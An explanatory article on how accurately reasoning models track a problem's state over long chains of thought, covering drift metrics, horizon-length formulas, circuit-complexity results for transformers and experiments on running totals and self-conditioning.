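# How accurately reasoning models track a problem's state over long chains of thought

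## What a problem state is and how drift is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and one instance of it is a trace. On hard problems, a trace can run to many thousands of words, and in much of it the model writes down the problem's current state, changes something, and writes down the new state. State tracking means keeping this record correct. A model that loses track of a chess position will eventually try to move a piece that is no longer there, even if it understands chess strategy well.

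The problem state is everything about the situation that determines which moves are legal and what they lead to. In chess, it includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether each side may still castle, and whether a pawn has just made the double advance that permits an en passant capture, so two boards that look identical can be in different states. For a row of labelled cups being shuffled, the state is their order, which mathematicians call a permutation. For a storeroom, it is the inventory, the number of each item on the shelf, which determines whether the next order can be filled. A step is one change to the state according to a rule, such as a chess move, a swap of two cups or a delivery of twelve boxes.

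Solving a problem takes planning, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution, which means carrying them out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) stresses the distinction because a model that fails a long puzzle may have had a bad plan, or may have made a mistake while carrying out a good one. Following a list of swaps dictated by the experimenter requires only execution. Solving a chess problem requires both, and the planning depends on execution because a player considering a move has to work out the resulting position.

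State tracking also matters to people who study AI risk, because it can affect how well a model optimises, meaning how well it picks a high-scoring course of action out of many possible ones. A standard way to optimise is to search, which involves trying a line, seeing where it leads, rejecting it, and returning to an earlier state (backtracking) to try another branch. Reasoning traces are full of text that reads like search. If the states in that text are accurate, the model is comparing real options, and a longer chain of thought can make it a stronger optimiser, perhaps one that finds plans nobody anticipated. But a model that gets the states wrong is comparing options that do not exist, and the extra text may add little to what it would have guessed at the start.

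State-tracking fidelity is how closely the state a model writes or acts on matches the true state at each step. A departure from the true state is called drift if it persists or grows over later steps. Researchers use several numbers to measure fidelity and drift, and a small example shows why one isn't enough.

### One slip among five cups

Put five cups in a row in the order ABCDE and give a model five swaps to carry out: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 5. The numbers refer to places in the row, not to particular cups. Suppose the model leaves out the third swap and does everything else correctly. A checker, meaning a program outside the model that holds the exact state, would produce this record:

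| Step | Swap | True order | Model's order | Update correct, given the model's previous order? | Cups in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABCDE | ABCDE | | 5 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE | BACDE | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE | BCADE | Yes | 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | BCAED | BCADE | No | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | ACBED | ACBDE | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | ADBEC | AEBDC | Yes | 3 |

The true final order is ADBEC, but the model ends at AEBDC. Its step accuracy is 4/5. Step accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the order the model had just written, whether or not that order was right. So the last swap counts as correct even though it yields a wrong row of cups. This is a fair way to measure how well the model performs a swap, because it penalises a single slip only once. But step accuracy can be high even when most of the orders the model writes are wrong. If the list had a hundred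 swaps and the only slip was still at the third, step accuracy would be 99%, even though 98 of the hundred orders would be wrong.

The first error step, the first step at which the written state differs from the true one, is 3. This helps anyone looking for the cause of the error, because they can examine that step, but it doesn't show what happened afterwards. The value would be 3 whether the model recovered at once or wrote nonsense from then on.

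One can also count the steps after which the whole order is right, here 2 of 5. This count reflects the slip's effect on the order, but it depends heavily on where the slip occurs. If the model had skipped the last swap instead, the count would be 4 of 5, and if it had skipped the first, 0 of 5, with the same step accuracy in both cases. The count also doesn't distinguish a row with two cups exchanged from a complete scramble.

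Scoring each cup separately gives a higher score, with 3 of 5 in the correct place. Some of that score is due to chance, since a random arrangement of five cups puts one in the correct place on average. If the experimenter asks only which cup is in the middle, the model will correctly answer B.

A model can reach the right final answer after its written trace has gone wrong. A test that scores only final answers will therefore overstate how accurately the model tracks state, most of all when the question has few possible answers. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, ran 6,000 trials in which five language models had to track a grid of objects, a set of variables or a web of alliances through 5 to 50 changes, and compared every written step with the true one. Of the correct final answers, 14.5% came from traces that had already gone wrong. On the alliances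 task, the hardest, this was true of more than half of the few correct answers from two of the models. All five were ordinary models from before the current generation, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and the team had no access to dedicated reasoning models.

In the cup example, an error stays the same size. Every swap is reversible, so it can never turn two different orders into the same order, and one missed swap leaves exactly two cups exchanged however many correct swaps follow. In a storeroom, by contrast, a recount that sets the stock of bolts to 40 erases every earlier mistake about bolts. In the alliance task that Chapra and colleagues built, a "friend of a friend" rule links agents to one another, and a single wrong link spreads to everyone connected to it. A model with the same skill at single updates could therefore appear to track state well in the storeroom and very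 poorly in the alliance task.

Step accuracy can fall when a model repairs its own mistake. Suppose the model has wrongly written ACBDE after step 4, then writes ADBEC, the correct final order, after step 5. Swapping positions 2 and 5 of ACBDE would give AEBDC, so the repair counts as a second faulty update and step accuracy falls to 3/5. Anyone who reports step accuracy for models that often check their work needs to see which of the counted errors are repairs.

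### Scoring a whole task

Task accuracy is the share of runs in which the model completes a task of a given length without any mistake. Both the cup model and the model that made the repair fail by this standard. Sinha and colleagues use this strict definition and list as a limitation that it doesn't credit self-correction. A looser alternative is to score only the final state, which counts the repaired run as correct but also counts runs that reach the right state by luck. The two measures can give quite different results, so published accuracies for long puzzles are not always comparable.

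When a model chooses its own steps, there is no single correct trace to compare with. For example, five cups can be sorted by swapping neighbours in many different ways. A checker can instead test trace validity, which is whether every transition in the trace obeys the problem's rules. In the cup puzzle, a trace is invalid if the model swaps positions 1 and 3 in one move, or if it says it is swapping 1 and 2 and then writes down an order that doesn't result from that swap. A trace can be valid without ever sorting the cups, or reach the right order through an illegal move. Validity measures how accurately the model follows the rules and updates the state, so it has to be reported with a measure of whether the model solves the problem.

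Rule-breaking and miscalculation are different faults. In the variable-tracking task of Chapra and colleagues, seven variables had to hold seven different digits at all times. Illegal reassignments accounted for 69.5% of the failures, and the team describes models that got the arithmetic right at each step but could not keep the assignments distinct over a long run. Their scoring also sets aside answers that a program could not read and answers that broke off partway. An answer cut short because the model ran out of room does not necessarily show that it lost track of the problem's state.

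### From step accuracy to horizon length

Horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls below a set level, usually one half. Under simple assumptions it follows directly from step accuracy. Let *p* be the chance that a single update is correct. Assume that *p* is the same at every step, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model never corrects itself, so that one error spoils the run. Then the chance of two correct updates in a row is *p* × *p*, and the chance of *t* in a row is *p*^*t*. To find the length *H* at which this chance has sunk to a level *s*, set

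*p*^*H* = *s*

and take logarithms of both sides, which gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), or

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

With *s* = 0.5, the horizon is about 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and about 693 when *p* = 0.999. When errors are rare, the formula is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that this improvement looks small on a test of single steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point and suggests that progress has nearly stopped, even though the model can work about ten times as long before failing.

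Even a step accuracy of 90% gives a horizon of under seven steps.

Chapra and colleagues fitted a single *p* to each model's results on each kind of task to see how well the formula holds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the variables task, the fitted *p* was 0.987, which implies that 52% of 50-step runs should succeed, and 55% did. The formula fits the grid results less well. The fitted *p* there was 0.929, so success should fall from 69% at 5 steps to 2.5% at 50. Observed success was 58% at 5 steps and 25% at 10, then stayed between 8% and 20% from 20 steps to 50. With only 40 runs at each length, individual figures are noisy, but success was lower than predicted at the start and higher at the end. Chapra and colleagues regard the one-parameter fit as good on both tasks, but a single constant error rate does not seem to explain the grid results, at least for this model.

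### Constant and rising error rates

The assumption most likely to fail is that *p* stays the same. A model might make more mistakes as its trace gets longer and the relevant line is thousands of words back. It might also make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Self-conditioning lowers the accuracy of later steps, but it cannot shorten the horizon as defined above, because it begins only after a mistake, when a run that must be free of error has already failed. Chapra and colleagues warn that this kind of contagion makes real success decay faster than *p*^*t*, but that does not follow for error-free runs. A tendency to make more mistakes in long traces, with or without earlier errors, does shorten the horizon.

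A quick way to check whether a model's error rate changes during a task is to compare its 80% and 50% horizons, the numbers of steps at which its success rate falls to those levels. If the error rate is constant, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.322, for any per-step accuracy *p*. With *p* = 0.99, the horizons are about 22 and 69 steps. If the error rate rises during the task, success stays high for a while and then drops sharply, so the ratio is higher. It is about 0.57 when the error rate grows in proportion to the number of steps taken. If the error rate falls during the task, the ratio is below 0.322.

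The best-known use of this idea is for tasks measured in hours. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI agents, times human experts on a set of software tasks and then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, where length is human working time rather than the agent's time or number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant chance of failure per human minute fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord suggests that this is because a long task is a chain of subtasks, each of which the agent must get right, and because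 agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

The ratios in METR's data are lower than a third. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered consistent with a constant failure rate given the noise in the data. Ord later gave up the constant rate, citing an analysis by Gus Hamilton in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of reaching time *t* without failing is exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*) and *c* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises over time if *k* is larger, and falls if *k* is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for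 every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, this means that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

Mixing easy and hard instances can produce the same curve even if the error rate on each instance is constant, and this matters as much for cups as for software. Suppose that half the instances in a test are easy, with a step accuracy of 0.999, and half are hard, with 0.9. Average success drops below 80% at step 5, because the hard instances fail early, but doesn't drop below 50% until step 33, because the easy ones rarely fail. The ratio of these two lengths is about 0.15, which is also what a *k* of 0.6 gives. At 300 steps the mixture still succeeds 37% of the time, while a constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give about 0.2%. The curve flattens because the instances that still succeed at long lengths are mostly easy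 ones. Ord had described this possibility in a footnote to the half-life paper.

METR's tasks are mixed. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and is inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also find that human time tracks difficulty unevenly. In their reanalysis, the difficulty of a task for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. For 29% of the tasks, the "human time" is an expert's estimate, not a valid measurement.

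Zhao (2026) proved this objection formally in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If tasks can differ in difficulty, the same success curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided that the curve is flat enough. For the type of curve that METR fits, this condition holds when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is in the ratios that Kwa and colleagues reported. So Hamilton's result, however precise, does not show that agents become more reliable over the course of a task.

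A mixture of constant error rates can never bring the ratio above 0.322, so a ratio clearly above a third is evidence that errors become more frequent as the task goes on, as long as the longer instances are not also harder per step. A ratio below a third does not show whether errors become more frequent. The ratio is also unreliable. METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the ratio only restates the curve's slope, and the horizons themselves can be very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

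Running every instance more than once gives a better test of whether the error rate changes along a task. At a constant error rate, two error-free runs of 20 steps are as likely as one of 40, since either way the model needs 40 correct updates. This is true of easy and hard instances alike, so it remains true when results are averaged over them. If the error rate rises along the task, the single run of 40 is less likely to be error-free than the pair of 20s, and if the rate falls, it is more likely. Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's records of individual runs. The data did not show a falling failure rate for any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, they suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the main analysis suggested a rising rate for nine of ten strong models, but the data suggested this for none of them once Zhao kept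 only the tasks on which humans had been timed.

The method needs runs that are independent of each other. If two runs fail together because a server was down, the result looks like a rising error rate. Software tasks leave a further gap in the reasoning, because a two-hour task is not a one-hour task continued for another hour and may be a harder kind of task. Zhao concludes that closing this gap requires experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. This is easy with the cups task, where one can cut the same list of swaps after 10, 20 and 40 steps and run each version many times, while keeping the difficulty of a single step fixed.

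### What the written text leaves out

All these measures assume that the model's state can be read from its text, but often only part of it can. A model may write BCADE after the second swap and then no other order until ADBEC after the fifth. It may have worked out the orders in between in its internal computation, without writing them. A scorer who counts the missing orders as errors will understate the model's accuracy, while one who skips them can't tell where a slip occurred. A model can also write a wrong order and later act on the right one, as in the repair described above, in which case the text was a poor record of whatever the model was using.

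When Sinha and colleagues made large models without reasoning training answer immediately, with no written steps, even the largest could not reliably add more than about six looked-up numbers. Such a model therefore probably could not follow hundreds of cup swaps without writing something down, but it may write shorthand ("the last two are now reversed") that a program has trouble scoring.

Companies often show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which also makes drift harder to measure. If the summary goes straight from the second swap to the fourth, a reader cannot know whether the model missed the third or the summary left it out. Researchers then cannot identify the first error step or establish whether the trace is valid. They can score only the final answer, which may be right by luck. Step-by-step scoring therefore requires models whose full traces are available, and these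 are not always the strongest ones.

Researchers can avoid some of this by requiring a fixed format, such as the complete order of the cups after every swap. This makes the trace easier to check but changes what the model writes. Writing out the whole state each time may help the model by keeping the latest order nearby in the text, or it may hurt by displacing double-checking that the model would otherwise have done. Chapra and colleagues found that making models spell out the state at length did not change how far they got. This is mildly reassuring, but they did not test reasoning models, which might react differently because a required format overrides writing habits learned over long training. A strict format also creates scoring errors. In that study, the scoring program missed about 2% of correct answers in a sample of borderline cases because the models had used unexpected separators.

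## What theory says a transformer can track

A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has to track every swap within a network of fixed depth. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then does a small calculation at each position separately. Each layer handles all positions at the same time, so a longer list of swaps adds parallel work but no layers. A 60-layer network does 60 rounds of work in sequence, however long the list is.

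Combining swaps in pairs takes fewer rounds than following the cups one swap at a time. The first round combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time. Each later round combines the results in pairs, until only one rearrangement remains. A list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough list, unless another method needs only a constant number of rounds.

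### Five cups and two classes of circuit

Complexity theorists study such questions with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations it must do one after another. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1), and they can take any number of inputs. Sorting and multiplication are both in TC0. In circuits for the class NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow as the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains all of TC0, and the pairing method shows that it also contains the cups problem.

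Essentially all known results place transformers that answer at once inside TC0, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A proof that following the cups is outside TC0 would therefore show that such a transformer can't do it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relies on a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 about the word problem for permutations of five objects. This problem asks whether a list of rearrangements, carried out in order, puts everything back where it started. It is NC1-complete, meaning that a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of this kind. If a TC0 circuit could follow five cups, TC0 circuits could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

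Five is the smallest number for which this works. The rearrangements of four or fewer objects break down into simpler operations whose order doesn't matter, and a shallow circuit can handle those by counting. Tracking five cups is no easier when the list contains only swaps, since any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. Asking about only one cup doesn't make it easier either, because five copies of a circuit that follows one cup could run side by side and follow all five.

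Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but this still appears to be unproved as of early December 2026. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems last checked on 10 August, lists the question as open. ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), which lists an archive's complexity papers, has no such proof among its newest entries up to 21 November. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a long-sought lower bound on the size of general Boolean circuits, from an OpenAI paper of 24 November. That bound can't separate the two classes, because it is for detecting duplicates in a list, which a constant-depth circuit can do by comparing all pairs at once.

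Part of the case against answering at once does not depend on any conjecture. Li and colleagues analysed transformers that round every intermediate sum to a fixed number of bits, which is closer to how real hardware works. They proved that these transformers fall inside AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gates. No AC0 circuits can tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones, which is the same problem as tracking two cups through a list of "swap" and "leave alone" instructions. A transformer of this kind must therefore fail to track even two cups when the list is long enough.

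However, "long enough" may be very long. Twenty rounds of pairing are enough for a million swaps, so a network with dozens of layers might be deep enough for any list a user is likely to give it, if it had learned the pairing method. The theorems also can't explain why the large models that Sinha and colleagues tested could add only about six looked-up numbers when they answered immediately, since adding a list of numbers is in TC0. That failure probably reflects what the models had learned more than what their architecture allows.

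### Why written steps remove the barrier

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token takes a full pass through the layers and becomes an input to the next pass. The number of sequential operations therefore grows with the length of the text.

For the cups, call the rearrangements in the list *g*₁ to *g*ₙ and the starting order *s*₀. The model has to write *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, where *s*ᵢ is the order after applying *g*ᵢ to *s*ᵢ₋₁. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and each can have its own token. The model can then produce *s*ᵢ in one pass:

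1. Attention fetches *s*ᵢ₋₁, the last state written.
2. Attention also fetches *g*ᵢ, the next rearrangement in the list. If the model writes one state per rearrangement, directly after the list, *g*ᵢ is always the same distance back.
3. The feed-forward network looks up the pair in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries and outputs the result.

If the list contains only swaps, a table of 1,200 entries is enough, because there are only ten possible swaps. In the earlier example, the model has written BCADE and must now fetch the third swap, which exchanges positions 4 and 5. The table then gives BCAED. A model that skips the third swap may have a perfect table and have failed only to fetch the right swap from the list.

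*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers two tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number. It constructs transformers whose attention heads copy from the one earlier position that meets some condition, and whose feed-forward layers act as lookup tables. When a transformer of constant width writes out its intermediate steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, however long the problem. Without those steps, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can do either task at every length, unless TC0 equals NC1.

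What a transformer can track depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can recognise every regular language. This covers any task that a machine with a fixed, finite set of states can do in a single reading of the input, including the five cups. According to the summary of Merrill and Sabharwal's result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

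Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with *T* written steps can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with *T* gates can, by writing the value of one gate at each step. Their argument also shows why a very short chain adds little. A chain of log₂(*n*) binary tokens can take only *n* different forms, so a shallow circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. The chain's content matters as well as its length. In an earlier experiment that they discuss, models prompted to write only a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered directly, as expected if the benefit comes from writing intermediate results and reading them back.

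Li and colleagues also tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch to compose permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. When models wrote out the running composition, even shallow ones could do the task. To check whether this was only because the intermediate results gave the models more to learn from, they trained another set to output the running composition at each position in the list, without being able to read it back. These models had the same intermediate results as training labels and still failed. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow models trained this way did well at moderate lengths.

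### Learning a method that works at greater lengths

The theorems of Feng and colleagues and of Li and colleagues show that correct weights exist for each input length, but the weights may differ between lengths. Li and colleagues also trained separately for each length in their experiments. A reasoning model has a single set of weights, which must be learned in training and must also work on problems longer than those in training.

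*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find suitable weights for a one-layer transformer. Each line of the paper's task names its variables, for example "b is a with this action applied", so the model can find the next action by name without counting positions. In the paper's experiments, the trained model's attention concentrated on the last state written and the next action, as in the construction for the cups.

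How far this skill extends beyond the training length depends on the algebra of the task. Huang and colleagues proved that training on short problems is enough to solve much longer ones when exactly one action leads from one state to another, as on a clock face, where only one rotation takes the hand from 2 to 5. When the model follows a single cup among five, many actions have the same effect, since 24 of the 120 rearrangements move a cup from place 2 to place 5. In this case, they proved that training carries over only to some constant multiple of the training length. They attribute the difference to attention, which concentrates sharply on the relevant lines in the clock task but gives some weight to distracting lines in the cup task.

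A small calculation shows why imperfect attention gets worse with length. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of scores. If the correct line scores *m* higher than each of the other lines, and there are *N* lines in all, its weight is

1 / (1 + (*N* − 1)*e*^(−*m*)).

A lead that gives the correct line 90% of the weight among 10 lines gives it only 7.5% among 1,000. A model can therefore be almost perfect at its training length and fail at a hundred times that length, even if it separates the correct line from the others equally well at both.

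Under Huang and colleagues' classification, a model should generalise better when it writes the whole order of the cups than when it follows one cup, because exactly one rearrangement leads from any order to any other. Their main experiment doesn't test this, because it compared rotations among six positions with a single object moving among five. They also proved that self-training can help with the harder kind of task. The model solves problems twice as long as its current ones, trains on the traces it has written, and can then solve problems twice as long again.

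Another approach, the inductive scratchpad, hides older states so they can't interfere. When the model writes a new state, it can attend only to the question and the latest state, so a chain of 100 steps is more like 100 short problems. The model still has to find the right line in the question.

Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) avoid that search in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* by updating the state while the model reads. After each chunk of input, a small added network writes a thought in words, compresses it into a fixed-size block of numbers, and adds this to the next chunk, so the state and the next instruction arrive together. Amos and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 operations until it was always right at those lengths, then tested it on sequences of up to 100. In one task, parity, the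 model tracked something with two states, such as a coin, through a series of flips. In the other, it tracked several whole-number variables that affect one another.

| Accuracy on longer sequences (%) | Parity, trained to 10 | Parity, to 20 | Parity, to 40 | Variables, trained to 10 | Variables, to 20 | Variables, to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 54.7 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
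| Chain of thought | 12.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 35.5 | 87.8 |
| Thinking states | 98.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 33.8 | 87.2 | 97.7 |

The chain-of-thought model trained on up to 10 flips scored far below chance. It may often have failed to reach a usable answer, rather than just miscounting the flips. Training on longer sequences greatly improved accuracy, so these figures are weak evidence about large reasoning models, which train on much longer traces. The recurrent method also needs training data that specify the correct thought at each point in the input, and it was less accurate than chain of thought on school mathematics problems (42% against 61%).

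### Error rates, large states and branches

In the constructions, attention always retrieves the right line and the table has no wrong entries, so the error rate is zero. A trained model approximates this, and the theorems don't bound its error rate. Even a proof that training succeeds on a simplified one-layer network doesn't establish how accurately a commercial model performs each step, and such a model may not use this method.

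Small error rates matter more when the state is large, because each state takes more tokens to write. Ten cups have more than 3.6 million possible orders, too many for each to have its own token, so the model would need several tokens to write one order. Suppose it tracks a deck of 52 cards by writing one token per card after every shuffle, and gets each token right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others. The chance that it writes a whole deck correctly is 0.9999^52, or about 99.5%. The horizon, where the chance of having made no errors falls to about half, is then about 133 shuffles, or nearly 7,000 tokens.

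The model could instead write only what changes. The general proofs that transformers can simulate any computer program use this method, reconstructing the current position from the record of earlier moves. This saves a lot of text when each step is a single swap, but to tell which card is now in place 17, the model has to find the latest line that mentions place 17 and ignore all the earlier ones. Distracting lines make this kind of retrieval harder.

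Backtracking adds another difficulty because the model has to find the right older state among everything it has written, including very similar states from rejected branches. An inductive scratchpad would hide the older state unless the model kept a copy in the latest one. In principle a transformer can do all this, because it can simulate a program that backtracks, like any other program, for as long as it keeps writing. But the theorems don't bound how often a trained model will return to the wrong state or carry part of a rejected branch into the current one.

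## Tests in which the model is given every step

Experimenters can measure how often a trained model updates a problem's state incorrectly by giving it the full list of steps, or a rule that determines each one. The model only has to carry out the steps, so a bad plan cannot explain its failures.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built a very simple test of this kind. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the experimenter sends one or more of the words, and the model looks up their numbers, adds them to its running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, and they are sent one per turn, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. The words supply the plan, and the running total is the only state the model has to track. The experimenter can lengthen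 the task by adding turns or by sending more words in each turn.

The seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest got the first total right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy per step would be below 95.5%. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

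The models were almost perfect over long runs when they did only the lookups or only the additions, with no total to keep. When they received the numbers directly and had only to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up each number, so most of the errors seem to come from combining lookup with keeping the total.

### Errors planted in the history

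The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The cause could be length itself or self-conditioning, since a longer conversation contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored step accuracy, so a planted error lowers the score only if it makes the model worse at the next update. In the example above, if the history shows 60 after "coach", the correct next answer is −4.

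With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed close to perfect, but even their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this second effect, self-conditioning, occurs because a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text tends to continue an error-filled conversation with more errors.

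Similar effects appear in other tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models often repeat wrong answers already in their context, and do so more as the number of wrong answers grows. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models scored 6.1 percentage points lower when they saw their own failed program, but no lower when they saw a similar amount of code from other, solved tasks. The drop disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters, so greater size may help in some tasks.

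Self-conditioning helps to explain why a run that has gone wrong tends to get worse, but not why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs were so short.

When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible explanation they offer is that reinforcement learning taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another is that the models considered each turn afresh because the software deleted their thinking from earlier turns. The models' traces did not refer to their earlier answers, which favours the second explanation. Models without thinking also did better when the experimenters deleted all but the most recent turns.

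Within a single chain of thought, the earlier lines stay in the context and the model has to build on the latest one. An experiment that deletes the thinking between turns therefore cannot show that a model is immune to mistakes in the trace it is still writing. Self-conditioning persisted when Sinha and colleagues put artificial step-by-step reasoning into the history of Gemma3 models, which are not reasoning models. Asking models to recheck their totals didn't reliably help. The Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

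### Thousands of additions in one answer

In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn and looked for the most words a model could be given and still get the sum right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, the limit was about six additions, and newer models have not done much better. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models of mid-2026 could reliably follow a chain of only five or six links when they had to answer immediately.

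With thinking, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 additions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate is constant, 80% success at these lengths means about one error in 9,750 additions for GPT-5 and one in 1,940 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

These figures may overstate how well the models track a state. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model can copy out the list, sum it in convenient groups and check the parts. The test scores only the final sum, so mistakes that the model finds and corrects don't lower its score. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran another version in which each word stood for a 2 × 2 matrix and the model had to multiply the matrices in order. Without written reasoning, models could not multiply even two matrices. Written reasoning again let them go substantially further, so its benefit is not limited to addition.

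Extra tokens help more when the model spends them in sequence. When Sinha and colleagues instead had a Gemma3 model spend the same number of tokens on many short answers and took the most common one, the model improved only slightly. The theory in the previous section would predict this, because parallel answers add no sequential steps.

### Finding the right earlier line

In the theoretical construction for the cups, the model has to fetch the last state and the next instruction before each update. Several tests suggest that fetching is a large part of the difficulty in practice. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with lines such as "S5 = S4 / S2". Average accuracy dropped by about 24 percentage points when a line could use results from up to seven lines back, instead of only the most recent ones.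 The arithmetic operations were the same, but the model had to find its inputs among more candidates.

Average accuracy in these tests fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. A single model with a constant error rate per step and 63% success at 5 steps would succeed only about once in 6,500 runs at 95. The observed decline is gentler because the average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard arithmetic. In many failures, the models gave no answer or answered before working through every step, rather than miscalculating. They almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

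Accuracy can fall when updates are farther apart in the text, even if the number of updates stays the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a task with six dependent updates scattered through a document. Qwen3-8B got all 30 trials right when the document was 2,000 tokens long, but only 10 of 30 at 28,000 tokens. The model could still find individual planted strings at every length tested, but it became unreliable at using one result to find and compute the next.

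Counting identical symbols makes it especially hard for a model to keep its place. In May 2026, Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants how many times a symbol occurred in a list such as "a, a, a" (*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*). The models counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly. Beyond its limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions but did little better, and some did worse.

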